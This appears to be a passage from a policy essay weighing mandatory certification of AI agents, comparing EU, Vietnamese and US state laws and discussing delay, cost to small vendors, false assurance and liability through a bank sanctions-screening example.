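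| Law or initiative | Object | Assessor | Required before release? | Outcome | Machine-verifiable proof about an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk system | Usually the provider, a notified body for some biometric systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Complies or not | No |
| Vietnam's AI law | High-risk system | Provider or registered body, depending on the list | Yes, with a transition period | Complies or not | No |
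| California SB 813 | Controls on a system or model | Approved verifier | No | No set verdicts | No |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | State registry | No | Registration | No, it covers auditors |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developer | Auditor | No, annual from 2028 | Audit findings | No, it covers developers |
| White House Accord | The companies that signed | External auditor, with internal controls | No | Voluntary commitments | No |
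| NIST initiative | Standards for agents | None yet | No | Standards | Possibly, through work on identity |

### The case for mandatory certification

Supporters of mandatory certification often point to the software standards for aviation, medical devices and cars, which are stricter where a failure could do more harm. The medical standard IEC 62304 has three safety classes. ISO 26262, the standard for cars, has four levels and includes fault injection, in which testers introduce faults to see how the system responds.

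A bank's customers can't inspect its AI agents, just as passengers can't inspect an aircraft's software. People outside the bank also bear much of the harm from missed money laundering, so the bank may spend less on testing than society would want. Both are good reasons for a legal duty to certify agents before release.

The comparison is less useful for deciding how to carry out the duty. An aircraft maker controls its software and changes it slowly, while an agent may depend on a model that another company updates. Aviation engineers also know much about which failures cause accidents, but nobody has compared agents' test scores with their later incidents. The older standards are stricter where the danger is greater, so they don't support applying one strict test to every agent.

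At a summit in Dublin on 14 October 2026, Hassabis called for proportionate certification. The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’* (2026) reports that he also wants the process to change quickly with the technology. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the same conference that AI needs new laws. The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026) reports that Smith also called for safety standards like those in other industries.

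ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* describes a more detailed plan that Hassabis published in July. A US standards body would test frontier models for security, biological and other threats. Participation would be voluntary at first, and developers who took part would share each model 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States.

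The plan would certify models, so the bank's agent would not be tested separately. Hassabis is also wary of legislating too early. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) quotes him saying that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation".

### Delay, small companies and false assurance

In March 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) judged that requiring certification for all AI systems would be impractical because AI could end up in so many products and processes (*Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness*, 2024). The agency thought a rigorous, independent and voluntary scheme could help buyers. It also reported that some commenters strongly supported licensing high-risk foundation models, the large general models on which other products depend.

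Agents have probably strengthened the NTIA's practical objection. Suppose 10,000 companies each run 20 agents and change each agent four times a year. If every change needed a new certificate, certifiers would have to complete 800,000 assessments a year, which would take 16,000 teams doing 50 each. This is an argument against certifying everything, but it doesn't refute Hassabis, who wants to test a small number of models, or the EU, which selects systems by use.

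The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) told the NTIA that licensing could slow the correction of errors in products already in use. If the bank's agent missed two sanctions matches a month and reassessment took three months, it would miss six more before the bank could use the repaired version. A law could reduce this problem by letting companies install urgent fixes at once and submit test results soon afterwards, though some bad fixes would then be put into use.

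Certification would also cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. A $60,000 certificate would take 20 percent of the annual revenue of a vendor with sales of $300,000, but only 0.02 percent for one with sales of $300 million. Engine, which speaks for start-ups, warned the NTIA of a "regulatory moat" that would protect large companies. OpenAI was among those that told the agency they supported licences for highly capable future models. Its support may be sincere, but a company that can easily afford a licence also benefits if its rivals can't afford one.

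The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* argues that Hassabis avoids this charge by exempting models from start-ups and universities that aren't at the frontier. The exemption protects competition but doesn't make a small vendor's banking agent safer. Vietnam's law instead offers start-ups and smaller companies help with the cost of assessment and free self-assessment tools. This seems better for high-risk uses, because the harm from a missed sanctions match doesn't depend on the size of the vendor.

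False assurance is harder to fix with money. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) told the NTIA that audits before deployment may not capture how a system behaves once people use it in a particular setting. A certificate could make the outcome worse if the bank stops checking the agent's work because of it. Suppose an uncertified agent makes 20 errors a day and investigators catch half, so 10 get through. If the vendor cuts the errors to 12 to pass certification and the bank then dismisses the investigators, all 12 get through.

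Mandatory certification therefore makes most sense for agents that could do serious harm and have tasks narrow enough to test, such as an agent that makes final decisions on large loans. For a general browsing agent, a legal duty to limit its permissions and report incidents would probably achieve more, because no certifier can test most of what it might do.

### What a certificate does to liability

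Pillsbury described the 2025 version of SB 813 as a "certification shield" that would have given certified developers an affirmative defence, which can defeat certain claims even if the claimant's account is true. The legislature removed that defence. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant in a lawsuit over harm but doesn't decide the case. Failing to follow such a standard doesn't by itself make a company liable.

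Removing the shield was probably right. If a lenient verifier had approved a faulty agent, the shield could have left an injured customer to bear the loss, and developers would have had a strong reason to look for lenient verifiers. But companies now have less reason to volunteer for an audit.

Vietnam's law gives the company that uses a high-risk system even less protection. The company must compensate the injured party for damage the system causes, even if it followed the rules. It may then seek repayment from the provider or developer, subject to any agreement between them. The exceptions are damage caused entirely by the injured party's intentional fault and, in general, emergencies and events beyond anyone's control. An outsider who hacks the system is liable for the damage, but the company or provider shares the liability if it was at fault for letting the attack succeed.

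A bank in Vietnam should therefore agree on repayment terms in its contract with the vendor before releasing a high-risk agent. It should also check whether the vendor could pay, since a right to repayment from a bankrupt start-up is worth little. The law encourages providers and users to buy liability insurance, which would help if the vendor could not pay.

In the EU, a provider that assesses its own system is responsible for its declaration of conformity, and claims for damages fall mainly under other laws. A customer who sues over a refused loan could still ask to see the tests behind the declaration.

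A certificate can also be evidence against the company that holds it. Suppose a certifier gives the bank's agent a conditional verdict and records that the agent failed on accented names. If a manager releases the agent unchanged and it then misses a sanctioned customer with such a name, the bank can hardly claim that it couldn't have foreseen the failure.
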